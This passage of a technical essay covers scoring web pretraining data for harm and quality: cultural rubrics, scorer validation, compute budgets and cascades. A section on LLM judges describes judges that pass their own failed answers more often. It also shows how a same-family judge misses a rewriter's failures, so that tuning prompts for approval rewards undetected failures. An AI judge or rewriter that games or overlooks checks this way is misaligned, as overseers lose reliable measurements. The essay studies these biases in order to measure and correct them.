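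We can learn little about cultural differences from these numbers, because each group labelled different texts and alpha compares only annotators within a group. A Greek and a German annotator could disagree about every passage without affecting either figure. To look for such disagreements, the team translated the marked passages into English, grouped those with similar wording, and had the group leaders discuss any that carried different labels. The published example isn't very convincing, because its two passages would deserve different labels in any language. The Greek passage, labelled as power, describes Erdoğan's closeness to Putin as part of his game. The German one, labelled as tolerance, is about a wish to bring Putin and Zelensky together.

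A more direct test would be to give every group the same 100 passages, carefully translated. This would work for offence as well as for values. People from India, Germany and Nigeria could rate the same pages for harm, and the researcher would compare agreement within each country with agreement between countries. The comparison within countries is essential because people from the same country can disagree widely. When two Czech annotators checked documents for Oepen and colleagues, one called 34% of them unnatural and the other 1%. If one of them had been Brazilian, the gap could easily have been mistaken for a cultural difference, when a vague definition was the more likely cause.

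According to research that Scharfbillig and colleagues cite, people in many countries value protecting the environment, but Brazilians associate it with saving water and Britons with recycling. A rubric whose only example is recycling might miss a Brazilian page about taking shorter showers.

### One rubric for everyone, or local ones

The main argument for a single rubric is that it makes scores comparable. A developer can say that harmful text is twice as common in one part of the corpus as in another, and outsiders can check the claim against the same rubric. A second, practical reason is that a multilingual model may use what it learned in one language to answer in another, so leaving instructions for making a poison in the Hindi data could undo the benefit of removing them from the English data.

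Supporters of local rubrics can reply that a shared rubric is usually written in English, and that applying it everywhere imposes its authors' norms on everyone else. The table compares how four invented documents score on the 0 to 5 safety rubric of Maini and colleagues with what local rubric writers might decide.

| Document | Shared rubric | Local rubric |
|---|---|---|
| A Bible chapter in Yoruba | No level really fits, but probably 2 for religion | 0 |
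| An Urdu essay arguing that God does not exist | 2 or 3 | 5, if the authors treat blasphemy as a serious harm |
| A Hindi guide to brewing beer at home | 1 where brewing is legal, 5 where it is a crime | 0 to 5, depending on the authors' state |
| The Hindi marriage advertisement | 0, or 3 if the annotator recognises prejudice | 0 or 4, depending on the authors |

Oepen and colleagues found that in up to 25 of their language datasets, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. A developer who scored documents like the Bible chapter with the shared rubric, and trained only on those with a score of 0, could lose most of the text in those languages. For the Urdu essay, the local rubric is the harmful one, because it would remove the views of a minority that already finds it hard to publish them.

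The brewing guide is hard to score with either a shared rubric or a local one. The shared rubric refers to illegal acts, so its scores depend on which country's law the annotator has in mind. A rubric for Hindi wouldn't settle the matter either, because Hindi is the main language of both the Indian state of Bihar, which banned alcohol in 2016, and neighbouring Uttar Pradesh, which did not. The marriage advertisement shows that even people in the same town may disagree, and a local rubric will reflect the views of whoever was asked to write it.

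A better approach is to share the descriptive part of the rubric and let local people decide what counts as harm. Annotators in every country would answer the same questions, such as whether a text gives instructions for making alcohol, criticises a religion, or selects people by caste. They should mostly agree on the answers, though they will need local examples, such as surnames that indicate caste. A second, much shorter document would list which answers count as harm in each place. Some harms, such as usable instructions for a weapon, should count everywhere. People would still disagree about the marriage advertisement, but the document would record what was decided and who decided it.

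### Validating a scorer with three annotators

A developer who hires three Maltese speakers for 40 hours each to score Maltese text for harm can cover about 700 pages, at five minutes per reading and two readers per page. The speakers don't need to be specialists. Scharfbillig and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the advantage of experts over non-experts at only about 0.1 in alpha. It matters more that the three differ in age, religion and politics, since three friends may share the same blind spots.

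They should use the first 50 pages, drawn at random, to check that the text is Maltese and was written by people rather than a translation program. This check comes before everything else because of the Bosnian result.

The next 100 pages test how well the scorer handles the language. The developer takes English pages with trusted labels, half of them harmful, machine-translates them, and asks the speakers to correct the translations. If the scorer finds 45 of the 50 harmful pages in English but only 20 in Maltese, it handles Maltese too poorly for a new threshold to help much. The developer should try another encoder or translate the text before scoring it.

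Before seeing the rubric, the speakers collect another 100 Maltese pages to test it. Some are pages whose harm they think a foreigner would miss, and others look worse to a foreigner than they are. If the scorer gets most of these wrong but did well on the translated pages, the rubric probably needs local examples or different rules.

The remaining 450 pages set the threshold. The speakers label 150 random pages that the scorer flagged and 300 that it didn't, without seeing the scores. The flagged pages give the precision to within about 8 percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure, because even if none of the 300 unflagged pages is harmful, up to 1% of all unflagged pages could be. In that case, if the scorer flags 1% of the corpus and is right half the time, its recall could be anywhere from about a third to 100%.

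The range is too wide for the developer to promise that the Maltese data is free of harmful text. Raising the threshold until most flagged pages are harmful is still worthwhile, because Maltese has so few pages that each wrongly deleted one is a loss. The developer should keep the pages just below the threshold, along with their scores, so that the next Maltese speaker who has a week to review pages can start with those.

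## Testing whether the scorer favours model-generated text

Language models now write many of the web pages that developers score. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, excluding pages with almost no text. The share was 33% for English-only pages, 17% for pages without English, and about 6% on .gov and .edu sites. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by measuring how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when people wrote nearly everything. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025, so a corpus that includes many older crawls will contain less AI-generated text.

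Most scorers are trained on labels produced by a language model, and they may rate machine text as better or safer than human text with the same content. Selecting by score would then raise the share of machine text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quality filter keeps 10% of human pages and 15% of machine pages. The machine share rises from 24% to 32%. A harm filter that drops 5% of human pages and 1% of machine pages raises it only to 25%, because it removes so few pages overall. A model trained on the selected text may then write more like earlier models and less like people. A biased harm scorer also lets through more harmful machine text.

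### Why a scorer might favour machine text

One possible cause is predictability. A language model writes by choosing likely next tokens, so other language models usually find its text easy to predict. Perplexity measures this for a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Here $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the $i$-th token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10. A scorer that gives higher scores to low-perplexity text would also favour formulaic human writing, such as press releases.

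A scorer might instead favour the style of its own model family. A Qwen scorer would then overrate pages written by Qwen but not pages written by Claude. A small classifier doesn't generate text, so it could pick up this preference only from the model that labelled its training data.

Surface features that match the rubric could have the same effect. Chat models tend to use headings, disclaimers and a polite tone. Suppose a chat model rewrites the forum reply about poisoning the neighbour's dog. It adds the heading "Important considerations" and a warning that harming animals is illegal, but it keeps the bait and the dose. The reply should still get a 5 for harm, but a scorer affected by the disclaimer might give it a 3. That scorer would make the same mistake if a person had added the disclaimer.

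### Evidence from chat judges

Most of the research is on chat judges, language models that grade chatbot answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had judges compare pairs of answers and found that a judge's preference for its own answers was related to its ability to recognise them.

Such a preference isn't necessarily a bias, since the judge's own answer may be better. Later work tries to separate bias from justified preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted "gold" score for the same answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether a judge prefers its own wrong answers more often than it prefers the wrong answers of an equally capable model.

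*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests 12 judges on criteria that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a unit test for code. It compares how often each judge wrongly passes its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. On code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. Some of GPT-5's ratio arises because strong models make subtler mistakes. When answers were grouped by difficulty, its ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and to zero in the other, probably because that group had too few cases. GPT-5 also got 97% of its verdicts on code right, so the ratio describes rare errors. On simple instructions, the judges' ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two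 were clearly above 1.

These results favour recognition over predictability as an explanation, because self-preference correlated with a judge's ability to recognise its own answers and with their length, but only weakly with perplexity. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written answers, which leaves little style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false.

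Most of this research tests whether a judge favours its own text or text from related models. A web corpus contains text from many models, so the findings apply more to developers who score text from a known model than to those who score web text.

### Evidence from search

Retrieval models rank passages by how well they answer a query, and many are encoders like those used in document classifiers. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets that pair human passages with machine versions of the same content. They measured which source filled the top five places, on a scale from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). The five models trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text on every dataset, while results for the other eight were mixed.

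Training on relevance labels seems to cause much of the bias towards model-generated text. On one dataset, the SimCSE encoder scored 0.384 before this training, a strong preference for human text, and −0.053 after it. The passages labelled relevant tended to have lower perplexity than the rest, as machine text does, so the training could unintentionally teach the encoder to favour fluent text. But perplexity correlated only very weakly with the scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so other features of the text must matter more.

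The same thing could happen when a developer trains a harm or quality classifier. GTE, from the encoder series that Maini and colleagues used, favoured machine text on 13 of the 14 datasets. Their classifier may not, because the layer that assigns the harm score may not use whatever makes GTE rank machine text higher.

### Evidence from document scorers

Some developers train their scorers on examples in which model-generated text is labelled high quality. One of the quality classifiers in *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper describing a web corpus, was trained on 400,000 documents. The half labelled high quality mixed synthetic text with pages that a language model had rated highly for educational value. Training a classifier this way directly rewards it for treating signs of machine writing as signs of quality.

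*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports the most direct test. Qwen 2.5 72B rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information, and three classifiers then scored both versions for educational value.

| Classifier | Original | Rewritten | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
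| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

With the first classifier, the rewritten pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas tested. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages passed only after rewriting. (The abstract gives 7% for FineWeb-Edu's classifier, but the detailed results give 6%.) These figures don't account for any pages that rewriting pushed below the threshold.

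Part of the problem comes from the language model that provides the labels. Three students rated each of 100 documents, chosen from those whose scores changed most after rewriting, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. But every rewritten page was both machine-written and in Wikipedia style, so the experiment can't show which of the two raises the classifiers' scores.

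The developers of SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus described in *It's All Training* (2026), report that *propella-1* scores it near the top for safety and completeness. To check that *propella-1* wasn't just rewarding an encyclopedic style, they scored 100 English documents from each of six corpora with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and SYNTH came first. But both scorers were trained on labels from language models, so they may share a bias toward model-generated text.

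Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found no such advantage when they ran human and machine-written YouTube comments through typical pretraining filters. The two got similar scores for educational value, though there wasn't much room for a difference because comments teach little whoever writes them. For document quality, machine comments from the simpler setups clustered in the middle tier, while human comments were more spread out.

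Nobody seems to have published a paired test of a harm scorer for pretraining data. The nearest evidence comes from hate-speech detectors. *HateBench* (2025) compared them on human and machine text, and a replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), found that they did much worse on the human samples. That gap may not reflect a preference for machine text, because the samples also differ in content and a detector can do worse by flagging either too much or too little. Machine text doesn't always look safer to a detector. In *HateBench*, 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful samples contained profanity, and OpenAI's moderation tool mistook at least one of them for hate speech.

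### When a higher score is correct

Model-generated text may deserve its better scores. A rewrite usually has fewer typos and no leftover navigation menus, and a chat model asked to paraphrase an insult may soften it. Level 2 of the safety rubric of Maini and colleagues covers mild medical or financial advice without disclaimers, so adding a disclaimer can rightly lower the score. But Idahl and colleagues point out that perplexity-based filters favour fluent nonsense, and a polished page may be entirely wrong.

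A developer may also want less machine text for the sake of variety, even if every score is right. This needs a separate limit on machine text, because a hidden penalty in the quality score would be misleading. AI detectors are not yet a reliable way to enforce such a limit. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

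### A test with paired paraphrases

To separate bias from real improvement, a developer can compare human-written pages with machine paraphrases that keep the harmful content. The human-written pages should come from crawls before 2022, and people should label them for harm from 0 to 5. Choosing pages by the scorer's scores would invalidate the test, because many of the pages a classifier scores 5 are false positives, and almost any rewording would lower their scores.

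The developer removes menus and other clutter from 100 pages at each level, then instructs a language model to paraphrase them, keeping every fact, threat and recipe, matching the length and tone, and adding no headings or disclaimers. The model should seldom refuse, because dropping the pages it refuses would leave only the mildest ones at level 5. People who don't know which version is which then discard the pairs whose harmful content changed and label the remaining paraphrases.

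For each level, the bias is the change in the scorer's score minus the change in people's labels:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[S(m_i)-S(h_i)\big]-\big[L(m_i)-L(h_i)\big]\Big)$$

where $h_i$ is the human version of page $i$, $m_i$ the machine version, $S$ the scorer's score, $L$ the people's label, and $n$ the number of pairs. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Level | Scorer, human version | Scorer, machine version | Change in score | Change in people's labels | Bias |
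|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

At levels 1 and 2, about half of the drop or more is real, perhaps because the paraphrases lost some mild swearing. Almost none of the drop at level 3 is real. In a corpus with about the same mix of levels as Dolma 3, the bias would average only −0.13 because most pages are at level 0, but it is largest at level 3, where Minder and colleagues put their threshold.

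Suppose the scorer flags 70 of the 100 human versions at level 3, but only 45 of the 100 machine versions. If 24% of level 3 pages on the web are machine-written, machine text would make up 37% of the level 3 pages that the filter misses.

Scoring extra versions of the same pages helps to find the cause. The developer could add headings and disclaimers to the human-written versions. If their average score falls from 2.9 to 2.4 while people's labels stay the same, the scorer is reacting to surface features. A model from a different family could also paraphrase the pages. If its paraphrases average 2.3, and those from the family that labelled the scorer's training data average 2.2, recognition of that family's text explains very little. To test whether predictability is the cause, the developer can check whether the paraphrases whose perplexity fell most also lost the most points.

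The same design works for a quality score, except that the paraphrases have to keep the explanations and the factual errors of the original.

### Rewriters and judges from the same family

A developer who uses a language model to rewrite harmful pages needs to check that the harm is gone, and often uses a language model for that too. If the rewriter and the judge come from the same model family, the judge may miss the failures the rewriter tends to produce.

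Suppose a model rewrites 100 pages and removes the harm from 80 of them (invented numbers again). Two candidate judges, one from the rewriter's model family and one from another, both approve all 80. Of the 20 failures, the first judge approves 10 and the second approves 5. The measured success rate is therefore 90% with the first judge and 85% with the second, so a developer who compared only these rates would pick the worse judge. Revising the rewriting prompt to get more approvals would make the problem worse, because it rewards failures that the judge misses.

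Using a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the text helps, but only partly. Minder and colleagues did this by having Kimi K2.5 judge comments written by Qwen. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with a majority vote of five models from different families, self-preference fell but did not disappear, and the quality of the judges mattered more than the mix of families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, which can include models from other developers. In Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's test, scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose when Qwen paraphrased the text, even though the classifier was trained on labels from Llama.

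The developer should also avoid telling the judge that a text is a cleaned-up version or who wrote it, because labels strongly affected the judges in Chae and colleagues' study. People should read a random sample of approved rewrites next to the originals. If they find harm in 6 out of 100, between 2% and 13% of all approved rewrites are probably still harmful, even if the judge's approval rate is high.

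## Budgeting the compute for trillions of tokens

A developer can estimate the cost of scoring a whole corpus by first counting the arithmetic operations required. A model with $N$ parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it reads, so a forward pass over $D$ tokens takes about $2ND$ operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about $4ND$ operations, for a total of about $6ND$. These estimates leave out the operations that relate tokens to each other, which only matter much for very long documents.

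If the scorer has $N_s$ parameters, the trained model has $N_m$, and both read the same text, then

$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}} \approx \frac{2N_s D}{6N_m D} = \frac{N_s}{3N_m}.$$

Scoring the data with a 434-million-parameter encoder adds about 5% to the compute needed to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Using a 7-billion-parameter annotator for a 70-billion-parameter model adds about 3%. When the trained model is small, scoring can take more compute than training. Maini and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and by this formula, scoring a token takes 1.4 times as much compute as training on it.

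Developers usually score more text than they train on, which multiplies the ratio by the size of the raw pool relative to the training set. Minder and colleagues scored a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens and trained on 500 billion of them, which raises the ratio for their encoder from 5% to 11%.

### Prompts, output and idle hardware

Unlike an encoder, a prompted language model also has to read the rubric and generate its answer one token at a time. The GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each new token, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Minder and colleagues reached 39–42% of their GPUs' peak speed in training, but only 5–15% when generating text with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. If reading runs at 40% of peak speed and generation at 10%, generating one token takes as much GPU time as reading four.

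Suppose that $P$ is the length of the rubric, $L$ the length of an average document, $G$ the length of the answer, and $g$ the extra cost of a generated token. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{\text{scoring}}{\text{training}} \approx \frac{N_s}{3N_m} \times \frac{D_{\text{raw}}}{D_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{P + L + gG}{L}.$$

The 7-billion-parameter annotator needs more compute when the raw pool is three times the size of the training set, documents are 1,000 tokens, answers are 150 tokens, and $g = 4$. If the software processes the rubric once and reuses the result, $P$ is close to 0, and scoring takes 16% of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model, rather than 3%. If the annotator has to reprocess the rubric for every document, and the rubric is 14,000 tokens long like the full instructions of Idahl and colleagues, scoring takes 1.6 times as much compute as training that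 model.

### Measured runs

The formula gives an estimate close to the GPU time that Minder and colleagues' training run took. By the formula, training a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Each of their GPUs sustained 415 trillion operations a second, so the estimate is about 6,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour), compared with the 6,300 the run took.

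At the same speed, scoring the pool with the encoder would take 670 GPU-hours, and the job took about 579. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the encoder read fewer than the pool's 1.15 trillion tokens. The pool contains many copies of high-quality documents, and the team scored each document once per file and copied the score to its duplicates.

Their second job, writing short first-person comments on 51.4 million documents, took about 13,012 GPU-hours. That is twice as many as it took to train the 3-billion-parameter model, for about a tenth of its documents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so by the formula, a GPU running at training speed should take about 0.016 seconds to read an average document and write a 53-token comment. It took 0.9 seconds. Slow generation explains some of the gap. The prompt also contained a whole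 constitution and a set of guidelines, and the model seems to have written an analysis and a third-person version as well as the comment used in the training data.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a much larger labelling job, in which Essential AI used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 23.6 billion web documents (24 trillion tokens) by subject, type and quality. The job took about a week on 512 AMD MI300X chips. The table compares it with the other runs.

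| Run | Output per document | GPU | Documents per GPU-hour | GPU-hours per million documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, 434M encoder | One harm score | GH200 | Up to 2 million | 0.5 or more |
| *Essential-Web v1.0*, 0.5B language model | 12 categories | MI300X | 262,000 | 3.8 |
| Idahl and colleagues, 4B language model, 8-bit | 18 properties | H100 | 97,000 | 10.3 |
| Idahl and colleagues, 4B language model | 18 properties | A100 | 36,000 | 28 |
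| Minder and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | A written comment | GH200 | 3,950 | 253 |

The first row assumes that the pool had about 1.15 billion documents, counting duplicates. The third row is a benchmark on 5,000 documents, and the fourth is a real run, in which 3,936 A100s annotated about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours. The chips and document lengths differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. But the comments took up to 500 times as much compute per document as the harm scores.

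Smaller language models save less GPU time than their size suggests. On an H100, the smallest *propella-1* model has less than a sixth of the parameters of the largest but annotates only 1.8 times as many documents per second (39.9 versus 22.4). By the formula, the smallest model does about 96 trillion operations a second and the largest about 358 trillion, so the smallest leaves most of the chip idle. The likely cause is work that doesn't shrink with the model, such as scheduling requests and checking the output format. A developer who has to pay for an H100 anyway might as well run the largest model, which is also more accurate.

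### Estimating and tuning a generation job

Before writing the comments, Minder and colleagues timed about ten candidate models on short samples and extrapolated to the 102 million documents they had first planned to process. The estimates ranged from 10,800 GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b to 1.7 million for Kimi K2.5, which they then used only as a judge. They also tuned the settings for each model that fit their compute budget.

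| Model | First estimate, GPU-hours | After tuning | Comments the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 10,800 | No change needed | 90.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37,500 | 21,900 | 95.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 50,500 | 28,800 | 93.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68,400 | 28,900 | Rejected earlier for quality |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 89,900 | 32,000 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 234,600 | 88,900 | Rejected for cost |

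The models' costs did not follow their parameter counts. gpt-oss-120b was the cheapest to run, though it is more than three times the size of the Qwen model they chose. They chose Qwen because it did best on the most harmful documents, where the judge accepted about 91% of its comments and at most 86% of any other model's.

The largest savings came from simple changes. GLM-4.7-Flash fits on one GPU, and running four separate copies instead of splitting one copy across four GPUs made it 2.4 times as fast. Storing the weights of GLM-4.5-Air in 8 bits instead of 16 cut the compute it needed by nearly two thirds. But storing another part of the Qwen model's memory in 8 bits corrupted its output, so a sample of the output is worth rereading after every such change.

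At its untuned speed, Qwen would have needed about 18,900 GPU-hours for the 51.4 million documents. The tuning saved nearly 6,000 GPU-hours, almost enough to train the 3-billion-parameter model again.

The last estimate, 21,900 GPU-hours, was still too low. The production run works out at 25,800 GPU-hours for 102 million documents, which is 18% more. Scaling up from a pilot on 10 million documents, which took 2,631 GPU-hours, gives a better estimate, within 4% of the full run's total.

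### Ways to save

Distillation usually saves the most. In an early example from social science, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) put the cost of labelling 6.2 million tweets through OpenAI's API at $8,990, compared with under $15 for labelling 1,000 tweets and training a classifier on them. API prices have changed a lot since then, but the saving is large because the number of labels needed no longer grows with the corpus.

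*Essential-Web v1.0* breaks the saving down into steps. The last column below applies each measured speed to all 23.6 billion documents.

| Set-up | Documents per second per GPU | GPU-hours for the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, full rubric, long answers | 1.4 | 4.7 million |
| 0.5B model, full rubric, long answers | 5.1 | 1.3 million |
| 0.5B model, full rubric, short answers | 50.9 | 129,000 |
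| 0.5B model, no rubric, short answers (the one used) | 70.3 | 93,000 |
| 0.5B model with a classification head | 189.2 | 35,000 |

Replacing the 32-billion-parameter model with one 64 times smaller made the job only 3.6 times as fast. Training the small model to output only codes cut the average answer from 791 tokens to 51, which made the job another ten times faster. The developers measured the speed of the classification head but not its accuracy.

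The small model's average agreement with two stronger models was nearly as high as Qwen's (0.71 versus 0.74, on a variant of kappa). But in one category, errors from extracting a page's text, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Part of that drop comes from kappa itself, since raw agreement only fell from 93% to 79%. A developer who cares about one attribute should still check agreement on that attribute rather than rely on the average.

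Labelling the training data also takes compute. Qwen2.5-32B labelled 104.6 million documents, which at its measured speed would take at least 20,000 GPU-hours, more than a fifth of the compute for the main run. Later tests showed that training the small classifier on 12 billion tokens worked as well as training on 82 billion, so about 12 million labelled documents would have been enough. It makes sense to start with a small batch of labels and generate more only while the classifier keeps improving.

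Reusing the processed rubric, known as prompt caching, takes little effort. It only works if the rubric comes before the document in the prompt, because the cached part has to be identical from the first token on. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the rubric was 2,104 tokens long and the average document 934, so caching avoids processing more than two thirds of the input tokens each time. The cached rubric still slows the model, probably because every new token has to attend to it and the cache uses memory that could hold more documents. Removing the rubric, which is possible only after fine-tuning, made the small model 1.4 times as fast.

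Scoring after deduplication can save even more compute. The Olmo 3 corpus had about four times as many documents before duplicates were removed. If a developer wants to keep some duplicates, as Minder and colleagues did, copying the scores to them takes almost no compute.

Truncation is riskier. Essential-Web shortened every document over 30,000 characters to its beginning, a random piece from the middle, and its end. This works well for identifying a book's subject, which is clear from almost any part of the text. But if one short passage in a 300,000-character book explains how to make a poison, the shortened version has only about a 10% chance of including it. A developer could truncate documents for the quality score and use the full text for the harm score.

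A single pass can also cover many attributes. The *propella-1* models read an average of about 1,900 tokens per document, including the prompt, and write about 140 tokens for all 18 properties. Scoring each property separately would mean reading the document 18 times. With an encoder, each extra attribute needs only another small layer on top. A developer who saves the encoder's vector for each document can add attributes later without reading the corpus again, as long as the vector contains the relevant information. A vector of 1,000 numbers at two bytes each takes 2 kilobytes, so storing one for each of the 23.6 billion documents would take about 47 terabytes, roughly half the size of the text.

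### What a cascade can't recover

A cascade runs a scorer that needs little compute on every document, and a more compute-intensive one only on the documents that the first one flags. If the first scorer uses $c_1$ units of compute per document, the second uses $c_2$, and the first flags a share $k$ of the corpus, the average compute per document is $c_1 + kc_2$.

*Deep Ignorance* used a cascade to look for text related to biological threats. Only documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist went on to the second stage, a fine-tuned ModernBERT encoder. As a result, 91.58% of the pretraining documents never reached the encoder, which accounted for an estimated 0.83% of the operations used in training.

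That figure is higher than the formula's estimate. ModernBERT-large has about 0.4 billion parameters and the trained model has 6.9 billion, so scoring every document would take 1.9% of the training compute, and scoring 8.42% of a corpus as large as the training corpus should take about 0.16%. The flagged documents probably held far more than 8.42% of the tokens, because long documents are more likely to contain two listed terms, so a developer should measure $k$ in tokens rather than documents.

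The whole filtering job occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training the model would have taken about 15,000 GPU-hours at the speed that Minder and colleagues reached, so filtering used nearly a fifth as many GPU-hours as training, despite needing under 1% of the operations. One possible reason is that the GPUs stood idle while the blocklist ran on CPUs. If so, running that stage on machines without GPUs would avoid most of the wasted GPU time.

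The second stage can clear documents that the first one flagged by mistake. In the data for the final phase of training, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents, and with the encoder's review the figure was 4.96%. But the second stage never sees what the first one missed. If the first stage has recall $r_1$, and the second finds a share $r_2$ of the harmful documents it receives, then

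$$\text{overall recall} = r_1 r_2 \le r_1.$$

Suppose a developer has 3 billion documents, 60 million of them (2%) harmful. The first stage is an encoder that uses 1 GPU-hour per million documents (doubled from the measured 0.5 to allow for duplicates in that run). The second stage is the 4-billion-parameter *propella-1* model, which uses 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents. The recall figures are invented.

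| Plan | Recall of first stage | Recall of second stage | Harmful documents missed | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on 10% | 70% | 95% | 20.1 million | 6,090 |
| Pass on 10%, perfect second stage | 70% | 100% | 18 million | 6,090 or more |
| Pass on 30% | 95% | 95% | 5.9 million | 12,270 |
| Second scorer reads everything | | 95% | 3 million | 30,900 |

Even a perfect second stage recovers only 2.1 million of the 20.1 million missed documents, while lowering the first stage's threshold recovers 14.3 million. The loss from a cascade may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because documents missed by the first stage are often hard for the second too.

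The trade-off can be much steeper than this. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports a test of a simple fastText classifier on pages from 42 mathematics websites. At one threshold, the classifier found 74.6% of these pages and kept 3.8% of the crawl. Finding 98.5% of them meant keeping 47.9% of the crawl, which would have given a second stage almost 13 times as many documents to process. A similar classifier for programming pages found only 25.2% of them, perhaps because its positive examples came from software documentation while many of the test pages came from question-and-answer forums. These classifiers detect subjects rather than harms, and the developers didn't build a cascade on them, but a harm classifier could also miss a kind of page that was absent from its training data.

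The second stage's results won't show any of this, so the developer should audit the documents that the first stage didn't flag before running the second.

### One plan in dollars

These totals assume a price of $3 per GPU-hour and scale in proportion to it; actual prices vary between providers and change often. At that price, the plan that sends 30% of 3 billion documents to the second scorer costs about $37,000. Running the second scorer on all of them would cost $93,000. Writing comments on a tenth of the documents, at the rate of Minder and colleagues, would cost about $228,000.

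For comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the roughly 3 trillion tokens in these documents would take about 84,000 GPU-hours, or $253,000. The 30% cascade adds 15% to that.

The developer also has to pay auditors. An audit of 2,000 documents, with two readers per document and five minutes per reading, takes 333 hours. At $30 an hour (also assumed), that is $10,000, more than the $9,000 for running the encoder on all 3 billion documents. The audit still costs much less than running a bad scorer and then scoring the corpus again.

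## Setting thresholds for filtering, weighting, tagging and rewriting

Safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals were among the typical false positives in the audit by Minder and colleagues. If a scorer gives a data sheet for drain cleaner a 4 for harm, the effect of the mistake depends on what the developer does with documents that score 4.

### What each error costs

If the developer filters out a safety data sheet that the scorer wrongly flagged as harmful, the model never trains on it. Losing one page matters little, but a scorer tends to make the same mistake on similar pages, so the model could lose most of what it would have learned about chemical burns. In the same way, C4's blocklist removed much of the text in African American English. A false negative leaves a harmful page in the training data.

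If the developer tags harmful text, the model still reads a wrongly flagged data sheet, but with warning tokens in it. Maini and colleagues kept their warning token out of safe text so that it would signal only unsafe content. Tagging the data sheets would teach the model to associate first-aid instructions with unsafe content, and the search procedure that avoids the token would then steer the model away from giving them. If the developer fails to tag a harmful page, the model learns that some harmful text has no tag.

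If the developer rewrites flagged documents, a false positive wastes compute and can spoil a good document. An early version of Maini and colleagues' rewriting prompt often left out critical details, and a safety data sheet without its first-aid steps could be dangerous. A false negative leaves a harmful page in the corpus unchanged.

Weighting spreads small errors over many pages. Suppose each page gets a weight of $1-p$, where $p$ is the scorer's estimate of the probability that the page is harmful. If a corpus has 980,000 harmless pages with an average $p$ of 0.015, weighting removes the equivalent of 14,700 of them, a little from each. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such soft weights tolerate classification errors better than a hard cutoff. But a harmful page with a $p$ of 0.3 keeps 70% of its weight.

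Some methods train the model to predict flagged text less well, so a false positive does more damage than it would in filtering, which only drops the page. *DETER* (2026) combines this kind of suppression with filtering, and notes that the best data for one may not be the best for the other. A developer could therefore use the same score for both, with a higher threshold for suppression.

### The threshold rule

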